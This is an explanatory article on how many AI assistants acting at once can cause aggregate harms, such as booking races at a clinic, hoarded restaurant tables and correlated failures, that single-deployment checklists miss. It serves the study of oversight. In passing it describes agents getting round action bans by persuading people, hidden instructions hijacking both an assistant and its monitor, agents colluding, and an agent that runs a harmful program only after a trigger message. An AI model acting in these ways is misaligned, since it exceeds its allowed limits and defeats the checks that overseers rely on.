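# Aggregate effects of widespread AI assistants and the limits of single-deployment checklists

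## What AI assistants, deployment checklists and aggregate effects are

An AI assistant is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out actions for the person who gave them. Companies release these systems one product at a time, and practical safety guidance is mostly meant to help a company decide whether a given product is safe to put into use. Some effects come from many assistants acting at once, often using the same websites and competing for the same scarce goods. These effects can be hard to find by examining any one product, because each assistant may be working exactly as its maker intended.

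### Assistants and the parties behind them

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. In their example, an assistant books a restaurant by asking what food the user likes and when they want to eat, looking for clashes in their calendar, searching the web, checking the options with them, and filling in the form on the restaurant's website. An assistant works out the steps towards a goal its user sets, whereas a calculator or a translation program does one predetermined thing.

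The clause about expectations is meant to keep the assistant from surprising its user, and Gabriel and colleagues want it to check in before it does anything the user might not foresee. The definition does not mention the other people who wanted a table that evening, although Gabriel and colleagues say elsewhere that society's interests also count. A *user-aligned assistant* is one that pursues its own user's goals and gives no weight to the combined effect of many such assistants.

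Assistants also differ in whom they serve. A *personal* assistant works for one individual, while an *impersonal* one works for anyone who meets some condition. For example, a customer-service assistant in a company's app serves any customer with a question.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how to keep track of AI agents, defines three parties involved with every assistant. The *developer* builds the AI system, the *deployer* operates it and serves it to users, and the *user* is the person or group who gives it instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer. For example, OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the chatbot. In other cases, a software firm rents a developer's model and builds a tax helper or a shop's chat window on it. A *deployment* is one AI system that one deployer puts into use for a given purpose, and a single model can underlie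 thousands of deployments.

In early December 2026, OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI's *dots*, on sale since September, are assistants in the sense above, while a chatbot that only answers questions is not. Dots come with paid plans, so the number of subscribers is a rough upper limit on how many people have one, and far fewer may rely on one.

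Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat, as Keverenge wrote in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). It asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday jobs for a dot, such as spotting a jump in the internet bill and looking for a better deal, watching several websites for a flat within budget, or noticing that a television bought last month is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the user agrees. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) adds emails and purchases, and names Meta's Muse and a startup called Instinct as rivals. Until 2 December, individuals needed OpenAI's $100-a-month plan to have a dot, but the $20 plan now includes them.

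### A checklist for one clinic

A *single-deployment checklist* is a list of questions and safeguards that someone applies to one deployment before and during its use.

A clinic with four doctors and 8,000 registered patients replaces its telephone queue with a booking assistant. Patients write or talk to it. It looks at the calendar, offers times and enters the booking. The clinic is the deployer, the patients are the users, and a company elsewhere developed the model. Before the launch the clinic hires a reviewer, who works through questions like these:

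1. Over several hundred trial requests, some of them muddled, does the assistant book the right patient with the right doctor at the right time?
2. What does it do when a patient mentions chest pain? It should stop looking for appointments and direct the patient to emergency help.
3. Which actions need a person's approval? The assistant may fill a free slot, but only the receptionist may move another patient or overbook a doctor.
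4. Do patients know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can they reach a human?
5. Who can read the medical details in the messages, and how long does the clinic keep them?
6. Does a member of staff check a sample of bookings every week, and can that person switch the assistant off and go back to the telephone?

These are good questions, since a clinic that skipped the second might leave someone having a heart attack waiting for a Thursday appointment. Suppose every answer is satisfactory and the assistant works well for some months after it goes live.

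Then the patients get personal assistants. Three thousand patients give theirs the same standing request, to book the earliest check-up and move it forward if something sooner comes free. Each assistant checks the clinic's calendar every five minutes. That makes 600 enquiries a minute, at a clinic where the receptionist used to answer about 500 calls a week. The four doctors have 400 appointments a week, and the next assistant to check now takes a cancelled one within seconds. Some assistants book two appointments, because the clinic's rules allow it and their patient has not yet decided, and cancel one the evening before. An eighty-year-old who still phones the receptionist finds nothing free for weeks.

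Some of this is an improvement, since cancelled appointments that used to leave a doctor idle now fill at once. No one has broken a rule. The clinic's assistant still passes all six questions, and the patients' assistants would pass a similar list at the companies that make them.

The reviewer's checklist didn't ask how many other assistants would contact this one or how often, what would happen to patients without an assistant, or what happens to the calendar when hundreds of people each hold a spare slot. It also left out the chance that most of the patients' assistants run on one or two models, in which case they will tend to request the same times and may all misread the same form on the same morning. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give a very similar example in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, in which agents acting for well-resourced users keep monopolising appointment slots.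 They argue that such patterns may go unnoticed unless somebody studies the agents together.

The reviewer can fairly reply that most of these questions concern systems the clinic does not run. *Visibility into AI Agents* uses the word *service* for a site where an agent transacts for its user, such as a flight-booking website. The clinic is only a service to the patients' assistants. Its staff did not choose those assistants, cannot test them, and see only the messages that reach the clinic.

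### Terms for what the reviewer missed

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effect | The effect on society of all the assistants in use, taken together | One wood stove makes no difference to the air in a valley, and a stove in every house fills it with smoke. |
| Emergent effect | An aggregate effect that nobody can work out from tests of each assistant alone, because it depends on how the assistants interact or how alike they behave | On a busy motorway each driver brakes slightly harder than the car in front, and the traffic stops although there has been no accident. |
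| Collective-action problem | A situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it | One person stands up at a concert to see better, the rows behind do the same, and soon the whole hall is standing with no better view than before. |
| Externality | A cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision | A late party costs the family next door a night's sleep. |

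Double booking at the clinic is a collective-action problem. A patient who holds a spare slot gains a little freedom, but when hundreds do it, unused bookings fill much of the calendar and everyone waits longer, including the patients who double-booked. The eighty-year-old on the telephone bears an externality, because other people's choice of assistant has lengthened the wait.

A single assistant can cause an externality. If it pesters a stranger with emails, it burdens someone who had no say, and a reviewer looking at that product alone could catch the problem. A collective-action problem, by definition, involves several parties. An aggregate effect may be just the sum of individual assistants' effects, and whether it is determines how much a test of one assistant can reveal.

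### Multiplied effects and emergent effects

Suppose the clinic's assistant enters the wrong patient once in every 10,000 bookings. The clinic makes about 20,000 bookings a year, so the fault touches two people. If 10,000 clinics of the same size install the same product, it touches 20,000 people a year. That is a large aggregate effect, and arithmetic is enough to predict it:

expected harm = rate of harm per use × number of uses

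By the same arithmetic, even very rare faults matter in the most popular products. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gave an assistant one task a week, a fault that occurred once in a million tasks would occur 1,200 times a week.

A reviewer of one deployment can in principle measure the fault rate, limited only by the size of the test. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 bookings has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs about 30,000 bookings, which is laborious for a clinic but easy for a developer with simulated patients.

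The race for check-ups works differently. A single assistant that looks at the calendar every five minutes harms nobody, so multiplying its rate of harm by 3,000 still gives zero. The harm begins when many assistants compete for too few slots, so testing one assistant for longer would not reveal it. To find it, a reviewer would have to run many assistants against the same calendar or know beforehand how the others behave.

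Similarity among assistants can have such an effect even if they never interact. Suppose that each clinic's assistant breaks down on one day in every 10,000. If 10,000 clinics have unrelated faults, about one of them is down on an average day, and its patients can go to another clinic. If all the clinics instead run on one model and the fault lies in that model, they all break down on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The average number of lost days is the same in both cases, and so is the test result for any one assistant, but in the second case patients have no other clinic to go to. Such a joint breakdown is a *correlated failure*. It is possible because many people rely on the same or similar models, which is called a *monoculture*.

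Lee and colleagues draw the boundary more narrowly. They look for emergence where a large population of agents interacts over time, and they point out that commercial chatbots serve billions of users without influencing one another, so scale alone is not enough. That fits the wrong bookings, whose total is only a sum. But it would leave out the clinics that break down together without exchanging messages, so the definition in the table includes likeness as well as interaction. As evidence about interaction, they cite simulations in which populations of agents developed strong shared biases although the individual agents had none. They conclude that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from single agents. This evidence is experimental for now, and they say that no AI agent society in the full sense exists yet.

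In practice the two kinds of effect overlap. When the clinic's assistant books a patient wrongly, that patient has to book again, and in a crowded calendar the new appointment takes a slot that another patient could have used.

A checklist for one deployment can do much to reduce multiplied harm, because a lower error rate in one product lowers the total. Emergent harm is harder for it to address, and two papers from AI developers discuss the problem. In 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* for OpenAI, proposing a first set of safety practices for the parties who build, run and use an agent. They also named indirect impacts of wide adoption, which they expected to need further governance frameworks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) has 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research. Gabriel and colleagues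 devote one part of it to society as a whole, including cooperation, access and misinformation, and argue that existing tests concentrate on the model and so leave an "evaluation gap".

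## The case for judging assistants as a population

Gabriel and colleagues devote one chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* to what happens when many assistants deal with one another. They ask whether a population of assistants that each serve their users well would also be good for society, and call this the *cooperative AI problem*. *Value alignment* means making an assistant act in its user's interest within limits that society sets. A developer could achieve this for every user and still leave the cooperative problem unsolved. On this view, testing assistants one at a time is necessary but not enough.

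### Rita, Robert and two restaurants

Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner tonight, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. The choice is hardest if the town has only two restaurants, one serving sushi and the other pizza. The assistants could exchange preferences, but Rita may not want Robert to know hers. They could roll dice, or promise to go to the other place next time. Or the quicker assistant could book a table a split second before the other and insist on keeping it.

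Game theorists call this kind of situation Bach or Stravinsky, after two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. Suppose each diner gets 2 points for eating together at their favourite restaurant, 1 point for eating together at the other's favourite, and nothing for eating alone.

| | Robert's assistant books sushi | Robert's assistant books pizza |
|---|---|---|
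| **Rita's assistant books sushi** | Rita 2, Robert 1 | Rita 0, Robert 0 |
| **Rita's assistant books pizza** | Rita 0, Robert 0 | Rita 1, Robert 2 |

Sushi for both and pizza for both are each an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither assistant could do better for its user by changing only its own booking. Rita's assistant cannot work out which one to aim for just by trying to serve her faithfully, because the better choice depends on what Robert's assistant does. If the two assistants cannot communicate, they may have to choose at random, and the only stable way to do that is for each to book its own user's favourite two times out of three. Rita and Robert then sit in different restaurants five times out of nine, and each averages two thirds of a point, which is less than either would have got by giving in from the start.

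A reviewer who examined Rita's assistant alone would find that it knew her tastes and booked a good table. Gabriel and colleagues list four further abilities the assistant needs. It has to understand what the other side wants, even when they keep some of it private. It has to communicate, which includes deciding what to reveal, how hard to persuade and what to tell Rita. It has to judge how firmly to commit to a plan. And it should be able to use institutions, such as the convention of taking turns.

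### Racing to commit

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Rita's assistant could do something similar by paying a non-refundable deposit at the sushi bar before contacting Robert's assistant.

Gabriel and colleagues infer that the assistants most successful for their own users will be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest", and they think this could lead to an arms race between rival products. Each time Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has fewer choices. He may come to trust Rita less, without either of them realising that the assistants are the cause. The damage is small between friends, but Gabriel and colleagues would worry more if Rita and Robert were elected representatives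 who had left the details of a budget for schools and social care to their assistants.

A product test would probably score quick commitment as a strength, because the tester gets the table. The same ability can help both sides. In a *program equilibrium*, each party hands its decision to a program that can read the other party's program before acting. Each party can then promise to cooperate if the other does, and can check the other's promise instead of trusting it.

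### Why a loyal assistant takes more than its share

Robert and Rita have a reason to compromise because they want to eat together, but the parties to a collective-action problem, like the double booking at the clinic, have no such reason. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

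Say the town has 1,000 diners. A set of spare reservations is worth 3 points to the diner who holds it, and costs the town 10 points in tables that people cannot get, spread evenly over all 1,000. The holder gains 3 points, bears a hundredth of a point of the cost, and comes out 2.99 ahead. If everyone does the same, each diner gains 3 points and bears 10, and so ends up 7 points worse off than if nobody had done it. With *b* for the benefit to the holder, *c* for the total cost and *N* for the number of people who share it, the trap exists whenever

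*c*/*N* < *b* < *c*

As the town grows, *c*/*N* shrinks and the trap becomes easier to fall into. An assistant that counts only its own user's points will book every time, which is correct under its instructions.

People could always have done this by telephone, but it would have taken an evening, and the restaurants might have remembered their names. Gabriel and colleagues expect user-aligned assistants to weaken such restraints. Many people would gain a powerful way to pursue their own interests, while the social norms and concern for reputation that usually hold them back might not carry over. Software that buys up tickets for resale at a profit is a precedent.

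Laws solve some of these problems. A developer can build in a rule that assistants must pay for goods, and a regulator can penalise any company that attracts customers by leaving the rule out. Other cases are hard to settle with a rule. Whether someone who can see the neighbourhood fireworks well from the street should buy a ticket depends on local custom and on how many others pay, and the answer changes over time. Gabriel and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could write a complete list of constraints in advance. Unequal access to assistants and the spread of misinformation, which they cover in separate chapters, raise similar conflicts between one user's advantage and the common good.

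### One user's optimum and everyone's equilibrium

The chapter closes by contrasting two kinds of mathematics. Aligning an assistant with its user is, with some caricature, a *constrained optimisation* problem, in which the task is to find the best action for the user among those that the rules allow:

maximise (benefit to the user) within (limits from law, social values and the developer)

An assistant that checks a clinic's calendar every five minutes serves the patient well. Frequent checks lead to an earlier appointment, and no rule forbids them.

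Cooperation among many assistants is a *dynamical systems* problem. Here the task is to work out how a whole system changes over time:

state next week = *F*(state this week)

The state includes what every assistant, patient and clinic is doing, and *F* describes how they all react to one another. An equilibrium is a state that *F* leaves unchanged. If all the patients' assistants checked the clinic's calendar once a day, everyone would have about the same chance of getting a cancelled slot. But a patient whose assistant checked every hour would have an advantage, so others would follow. Each increase would be optimal for the user whose assistant made it, and the checking would become more frequent until the clinic's website could handle no more. Everyone would then have about the same chance again, but the clinic would pay far more for its website.

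Some changes are hard to reverse. Gabriel and colleagues cite research suggesting that cooperation can collapse after a small change in conditions and return only after a larger change in the opposite direction. Patients might, for instance, start to hold spare appointments when the wait passes three weeks and stop only when it falls below one week. A clinic that cut its wait back to two weeks would still have the spare appointments.

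A system of this kind can also spiral out of control, and their example is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. US share indices began to fall steeply at 2.32 pm, and by 2.47 about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. Selling led to more selling, much of it by automated trading programs, until a mechanism called a *circuit breaker* paused trading. Twenty minutes later the indices had recovered most of the loss.

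Gabriel and colleagues report that many experts blamed the programs. Hammond and colleagues are more cautious, and cite later research that found high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The episode is therefore good evidence that fast automated systems can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can start one. The exchanges also had the means and authority to pause trading, whereas nobody could pause all the assistants competing for a town's restaurant tables or doctors' appointments.

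Gabriel and colleagues think laboratory tests may go a long way towards solving alignment, but they consider it "infeasible to model the multiscale societal effects" of assistants through small controlled experiments alone. A trial with fifty assistants and a simulated calendar would probably reproduce the race for slots. It would not show whether patients without an assistant would feel forced to get one, or whether clinics would close their telephone lines, and either change would alter the race. Gabriel and colleagues would therefore be sceptical of safety claims made before release and keep measuring the effects on society afterwards, especially on people who do not use assistants. They also suggest that regulators may need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant, much as aircraft makers have to recall a faulty product.

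### When serving the user counts as misalignment

An earlier chapter of the same work widens the idea of alignment from two parties to four: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Gabriel and colleagues, who want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at the expense of another. It might manipulate the user for its own ends or the developer's, or let the developer profit at society's expense. It might also favour the user at society's expense, for example by creating externalities, so an assistant can be misaligned even when its user is delighted with it.

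They do not expect companies to reach this balance without effort, because developers have a commercial reason to build what users like and are most tempted to put users ahead of everyone else when the harm is spread thinly over many people. They also think the common standard that chatbots should be helpful, honest and harmless is not enough, because it gives no satisfactory answer when an assistant helps its user get a scarce opportunity that someone else then loses.

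Always putting society first would not solve the problem, because the list also includes assistants that unduly restrict their users for the sake of a collective goal. The judgment therefore depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues leave that to principles the public would choose through fair deliberation, but developers do not yet have such principles. In the restaurant example, one diner's spare reservations barely affect anyone else, but a thousand diners doing the same would spoil the evening for the whole town. Whether an assistant favours its user too much can therefore also depend on how many others behave as it does, which a reviewer cannot discover by examining that assistant.

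### What many assistants could do for cooperation

Gabriel and colleagues also think assistants could solve collective-action problems that people have so far failed to solve. Drivers could share their destinations, for instance, so their assistants can spread traffic over several routes. Households could let assistants run washing machines when green electricity is plentiful. The assistants would need to coordinate, because if each picked the best hour separately, they might all pick the same one.

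Assistants might also act as mediators. They could help a group agree on a shared investment or find common ground in a political dispute, and researchers have already tuned language models to help people with differing views reach agreement. Collective projects are often worth joining only once enough people take part, and assistants might help gather those people by strengthening loose ties between them. In trade or climate talks, assistants could search through many more possible agreements than negotiators in a room can consider.

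Hammond and colleagues add that similarity between assistants could help them cooperate. An assistant that meets a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice it does, whether that is to cooperate or to cheat. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. If assistants did act on it, the reliance on a few models, which makes their failures coincide, could also make them more cooperative.

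### From one chapter to a field of study

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the broadest attempt to put the risks in order. Its authors come from universities, AI companies and research institutes, and they left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They sort what remains into three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it.
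- *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that another arrangement would have improved for some without harming anyone. The hoarded restaurant tables belong here.
- *Collusion* is cooperation that society does not want, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" identifies seven risk factors behind failures among interacting AI agents, including private information, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, and selection pressures that favour aggressive behaviour.

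Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of a language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, while the same models without the special training failed twice. Each specialised model had learned its own convention correctly and would have passed a test in its own country. The pairing is artificial, since drivers on one road normally follow one convention. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating.

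They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may worsen as agents become more capable, because the agents' goals conflict with what society wants. Their evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Investigations found margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. The finding comes from a real market, but the programs were much simpler than today's assistants and worked for sellers.

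Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough, because capable agents that are each faithful to their own users may together produce disastrous results, even when their goals are very similar. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in a formal model that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe as a group. For example, an agent may run a harmful program only after receiving a certain message, which it never receives when alone. The proof does not show how often such groups occur.

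A related problem can arise inside a single product. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh describe a fictional workplace chatbot that combines several companies' components. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, one component adds their recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. This is a reason to test whole systems, but a reviewer could find the fault by testing the assembled product, without studying a population of them.

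In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report commissioned by Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so governance should address the system of interacting agents. They compare agents with a company's staff, whom managers can supervise, audit and dismiss. But agents can pass on a mistake faster than a person can step in, dismissal does not deter them, and a flaw in one specification appears identically in every copy. The controls they propose depend on how much governance the agents share. They also describe a *population-scale monitoring gap*, in which an organisation may see everything its own agents do and still not see the wider pattern they contribute to.

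Lee and colleagues go furthest and want a separate science of agent societies. A population qualifies only if its agents pursue their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. Trading programs on a stock exchange do not qualify because they carry out strategies that firms have fixed in advance, so the flash crash would count as an event in a society of firms. Personal assistants that meet on the open internet without common rules, like those racing for the clinic's appointments, do not qualify either. Lee and colleagues' conclusion still applies to these assistants. They write that alignment "can no longer remain solely a single-model property" and that safety depends partly on the institutions in which agents operate.

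### Foresight with few tests

Much of this case is foresight, and Gabriel and colleagues describe their own method as ethical foresight. Rita and Robert are invented, and the real precedents, ticket-buying software and trading programs, were narrow tools. Reid and colleagues found in talks with Australian companies that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. They do not cover dealings between two consumers' agents, which is Rita and Robert's situation. They write that agents may come to shape the infrastructure they operate on, but that nobody has yet observed this at scale.

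The agreement among these works is also less independent than it looks. Iason Gabriel and Edward Hughes, who wrote the cooperation chapter with two colleagues, also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and three other people worked on both publications. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of systems with many agents, so their list of failures cannot show whether the harms outweigh the gains.

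Even a reader who accepts the argument would struggle to apply it. Gabriel and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of society, but they name no measure and no level at which anyone should act, and they expect the measures to need repeated revision. Someone responsible for the clinic's town would have to choose what to count, perhaps the share of appointments that are duplicate bookings, or the wait for people who telephone. They would also need figures from before the assistants arrived.

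If a laboratory experiment with fifty assistants cannot show that a population is safe, it cannot show that a population is dangerous either. Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless end their chapter by pointing to laboratory games, in which researchers compare how people and AI agents behave in collective-action problems, as a basis for rigorous study. This is compatible with doubts about small experiments if researchers use the games to identify a mechanism, such as a race to commit, and use data from actual use to measure how large its effect is.

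Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could already build plausible versions of the agents its own agents will meet and test against those. They warn that the result depends heavily on the company's assumptions about how other people's agents work.

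## The case for checking deployments one at a time

Testing one deployment requires far fewer guesses about how other people's agents will behave than testing many assistants together. A clinic's reviewer can run several hundred trial bookings in a week, and the clinic can correct errors before patients notice them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues, generalizes this kind of testing. It first considers who should be responsible for the damage when an assistant makes a mistake, then proposes seven practices that regulators, insurers and courts could draw on as a standard.

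### The ticket to Japan

In their example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked purchases the user had not approved, the user could have done the shopping in person, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase. Each can therefore blame the others, and the cost may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

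Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every "uncompensated direct harm" that an AI agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it as cheaply as possible. Suppose the ticket costs $1,500 and the assistant makes such a mistake once in 10,000 shopping tasks. The expected loss is then 15 cents a task. A confirmation step would prevent it, but would cost the deployer 5 cents a task in impatient customers. If users bear the loss, the deployer saves 5 cents by leaving the step out. If the deployer has to refund the tickets, it saves 10 cents by putting the step in. In general, a precaution is worth taking when

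*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm it prevents and *L* the size of the loss. Accountability makes one party pay both sides of the comparison.

For this to work, people need to know what each party should have done. Agreed practices exist so that, after an accident, an investigator can compare the conduct of the developer, the deployer and the user with what prudent ones do. Shavit and colleagues had no strong view on how the law should then divide responsibility, and the question is still open. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. The agency now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

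The word "direct" limits the argument to harms that can be traced to one assistant. The plane ticket had one price and one victim, and one assistant bought it. The eighty-year-old who waits weeks for a clinic appointment is also harmed, but 3,000 assistants each caused a small part of the delay, and none of them made a mistake.

### Seven practices at the clinic

Before release, the deployer or the user should find out whether the assistant is *suitable for the task*, meaning that it works reliably in the conditions it will meet. Small error rates matter because they compound. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Shavit and colleagues describe a company that tested a troubleshooting agent separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning. An agent may pass each of these tests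 and still fail to combine the skills, so they also recommend trials of the whole task in conditions close to real use. At the clinic, such trials would catch wrong bookings and a careless response to chest pain. They would reveal the race for check-ups only if the reviewer included a few thousand other assistants in the test, before patients had them.

*Limits on actions and requirements for approval* reduce the damage an unreliable assistant can do. A deployer might require the user to authorise any large, irreversible payment, and might make the assistant pause at intervals until a person lets it continue. But people who have to approve many requests soon stop reading them, and a capable agent could get round a ban by persuading someone by email to take the forbidden step. Approval does little about collective effects, because the person who gives it is the one who benefits. A diner whose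 assistant proposes to hold a table at every restaurant in town may well agree. A cap of one reservation per evening would work better if every deployer imposed it, but a deployer that imposed it alone might lose customers to rivals that didn't.

A developer can also train sensible *default behaviours* into the model. The assistant might assume that users would prefer it not to spend their money, ask when it is unsure what they want, and choose the least disruptive way of reaching the goal. One developer's defaults carry over into thousands of products, so a default against holding spare appointments would help the clinic considerably. But users can usually overrule a default, and an assistant that sees only its own task can't easily judge what is least disruptive. An enquiry every five minutes disrupts nobody when only one assistant makes it. A shared default can even create the problem,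 for instance if every assistant tries to book the first slot on Monday morning.

*Legibility* means that the user can see what the assistant did and why. The deployer can display the model's written reasoning, but models don't always rely on the reasoning they write down, and it may run to thousands of words per action. A ledger of actions is simpler. It doesn't slow the assistant, so it can include steps too minor to need approval, and it would help a user spot the plane ticket in time. For a patient's personal assistant, the ledger would show 288 permitted enquiries a day to the clinic's calendar, but the patient cannot see the other 2,999 ledgers.

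Since few users will read such records, a second AI system can do *automatic monitoring*, comparing the assistant's reasoning and actions with what the user wants. This may double the running cost, and a hidden instruction that hijacks the assistant may hijack the monitor too. Shavit and colleagues expect some deployers to cut back on monitoring to undercut competitors on price, which is itself a collective-action problem. Because the monitor only checks whether the assistant is doing what the user wants, it would pass an assistant that hoards restaurant tables. A large deployer could instead have it look for patterns across all users, such as thousands of enquiries to one small clinic. This would require combining records of private sessions, and Shavit and colleagues already worry about surveillance when monitoring serves only the user.

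*Attributability* would let an injured party trace an assistant back to a responsible person. Each running assistant could carry an identifier, like a business registration. Shavit and colleagues would keep it optional in many settings and let third parties demand it where money or private data is at stake. They are thinking of scammers, who would try to forge it. An identifier could also help the clinic. If the clinic knew which patient each enquiry came from, it could allow one booking per patient and end the double booking without relying on assistants to limit their own bookings.

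*Interruptibility* means that someone can switch the assistant off and leave things in order. If a user stops an assistant that has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, a script prepared in advance should tell the two guests that the meeting may not happen. The shutdown should also stop any agents that the assistant has started, and the deployer or the data centre should be able to step in when the user can't or won't. Here Shavit and colleagues do look at many agents at once. They suggest automatic shutdowns modelled on stock-market circuit breakers, which a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts might trigger. A company could pause all its own assistants in this way, but not its competitors'. Shavit and colleagues also warn that people may come to depend on some systems so heavily that switching them off would do too much harm, as with the electricity grid.

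### Adoption races and other indirect impacts

Shavit and colleagues did not think their practices would be enough. They devote a separate part of the paper to *indirect impacts*, which come from the use of many systems and from society's reaction to them.

One of these is the *adoption race*. Imagine coding agents that write software very quickly but occasionally leave serious security flaws in it. A company suspects that a competitor uses them without human review, fears losing customers and stops reviewing the code too. In the end every company's software is open to attack, although each would have preferred to go more slowly. Some invented numbers for two companies show how the trap works:

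| | Company B reviews the code | Company B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A reviews the code** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **Company A skips review** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A gets one point more by skipping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 if both had reviewed. A rule that applies to each company separately can change this. Suppose a company that skips review can expect to pay customers 2 points in compensation. Skipping then brings 2 points instead of 4 if the competitor reviews its code, and 0 instead of 2 if it doesn't. Reviewing is now one point better in both cases, and no regulator has had to study the two companies together. This works only if injured customers can trace the flaw to the company that left it there and the expected compensation is more than one point.

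The other indirect impacts are harder to attribute to one company. Agents may take over work that was too irregular for earlier software, and some people and firms will be able to use them sooner than others. Shavit and colleagues think this could help small firms that have never been able to afford expert advice. It could equally help large ones, which can run more agents and have private data to train them on. In either case, workers can lose their jobs to products that work well, without any deployment being faulty.

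AI agents may also shift the balance between attack and defence. Human staff can defend computer networks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Agents could multiply the attacks, but they could also help the defenders. Networks will become less secure if agents help attackers more than defenders, and more secure if they help defenders more.

The last impact is correlated failure. In Shavit and colleagues' example, a loan company's chatbots fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. A shared fault then disables all the chatbots, and lending stops. An employee who had asked for more staff beforehand would have struggled to justify the cost, because daily work gave no sign of the danger.

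Shavit and colleagues write that their practices may address these indirect impacts "at least in part", and that a full answer will probably need cooperation across the industry and measures across society. Gabriel and colleagues regard tests of single assistants as necessary. Both groups therefore consider such checks necessary but not sufficient, and they differ mainly over where to focus the work. Shavit and colleagues list 36 open questions about their practices, such as how much testing is sufficient and how to keep approval from becoming a formality, but none about the indirect impacts. Those priorities are reasonable for a company releasing a product next month, but they leave no one responsible for the indirect impacts.

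### How current frameworks treat the wider effects

Governments and companies have since written their own guidance, and most of it still addresses one deployment at a time. One of the fullest examples is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In January, the country's digital ministry presented it as the first of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published five principles in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) and described how it applies them in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026).

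In the United States, the general guide is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), revised in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a plan for a critical infrastructure version. The newest guidance for agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA.

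| Guidance | For one organisation's agents | For effects beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Suitable uses, limits on access, named responsibilities, tests, gradual release, information for users | A list of risks that includes collusion between companies' agents; advice to test agents together as well as singly |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Human control, transparency, alignment with what people expect, privacy, security | Shared benchmarks, published evidence and open standards, mainly for security and reliability |
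| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Minimal access, monitoring, shutdown, evidence after an incident, checks before a restart | Coordination with affected parties, notice to the government, public information |

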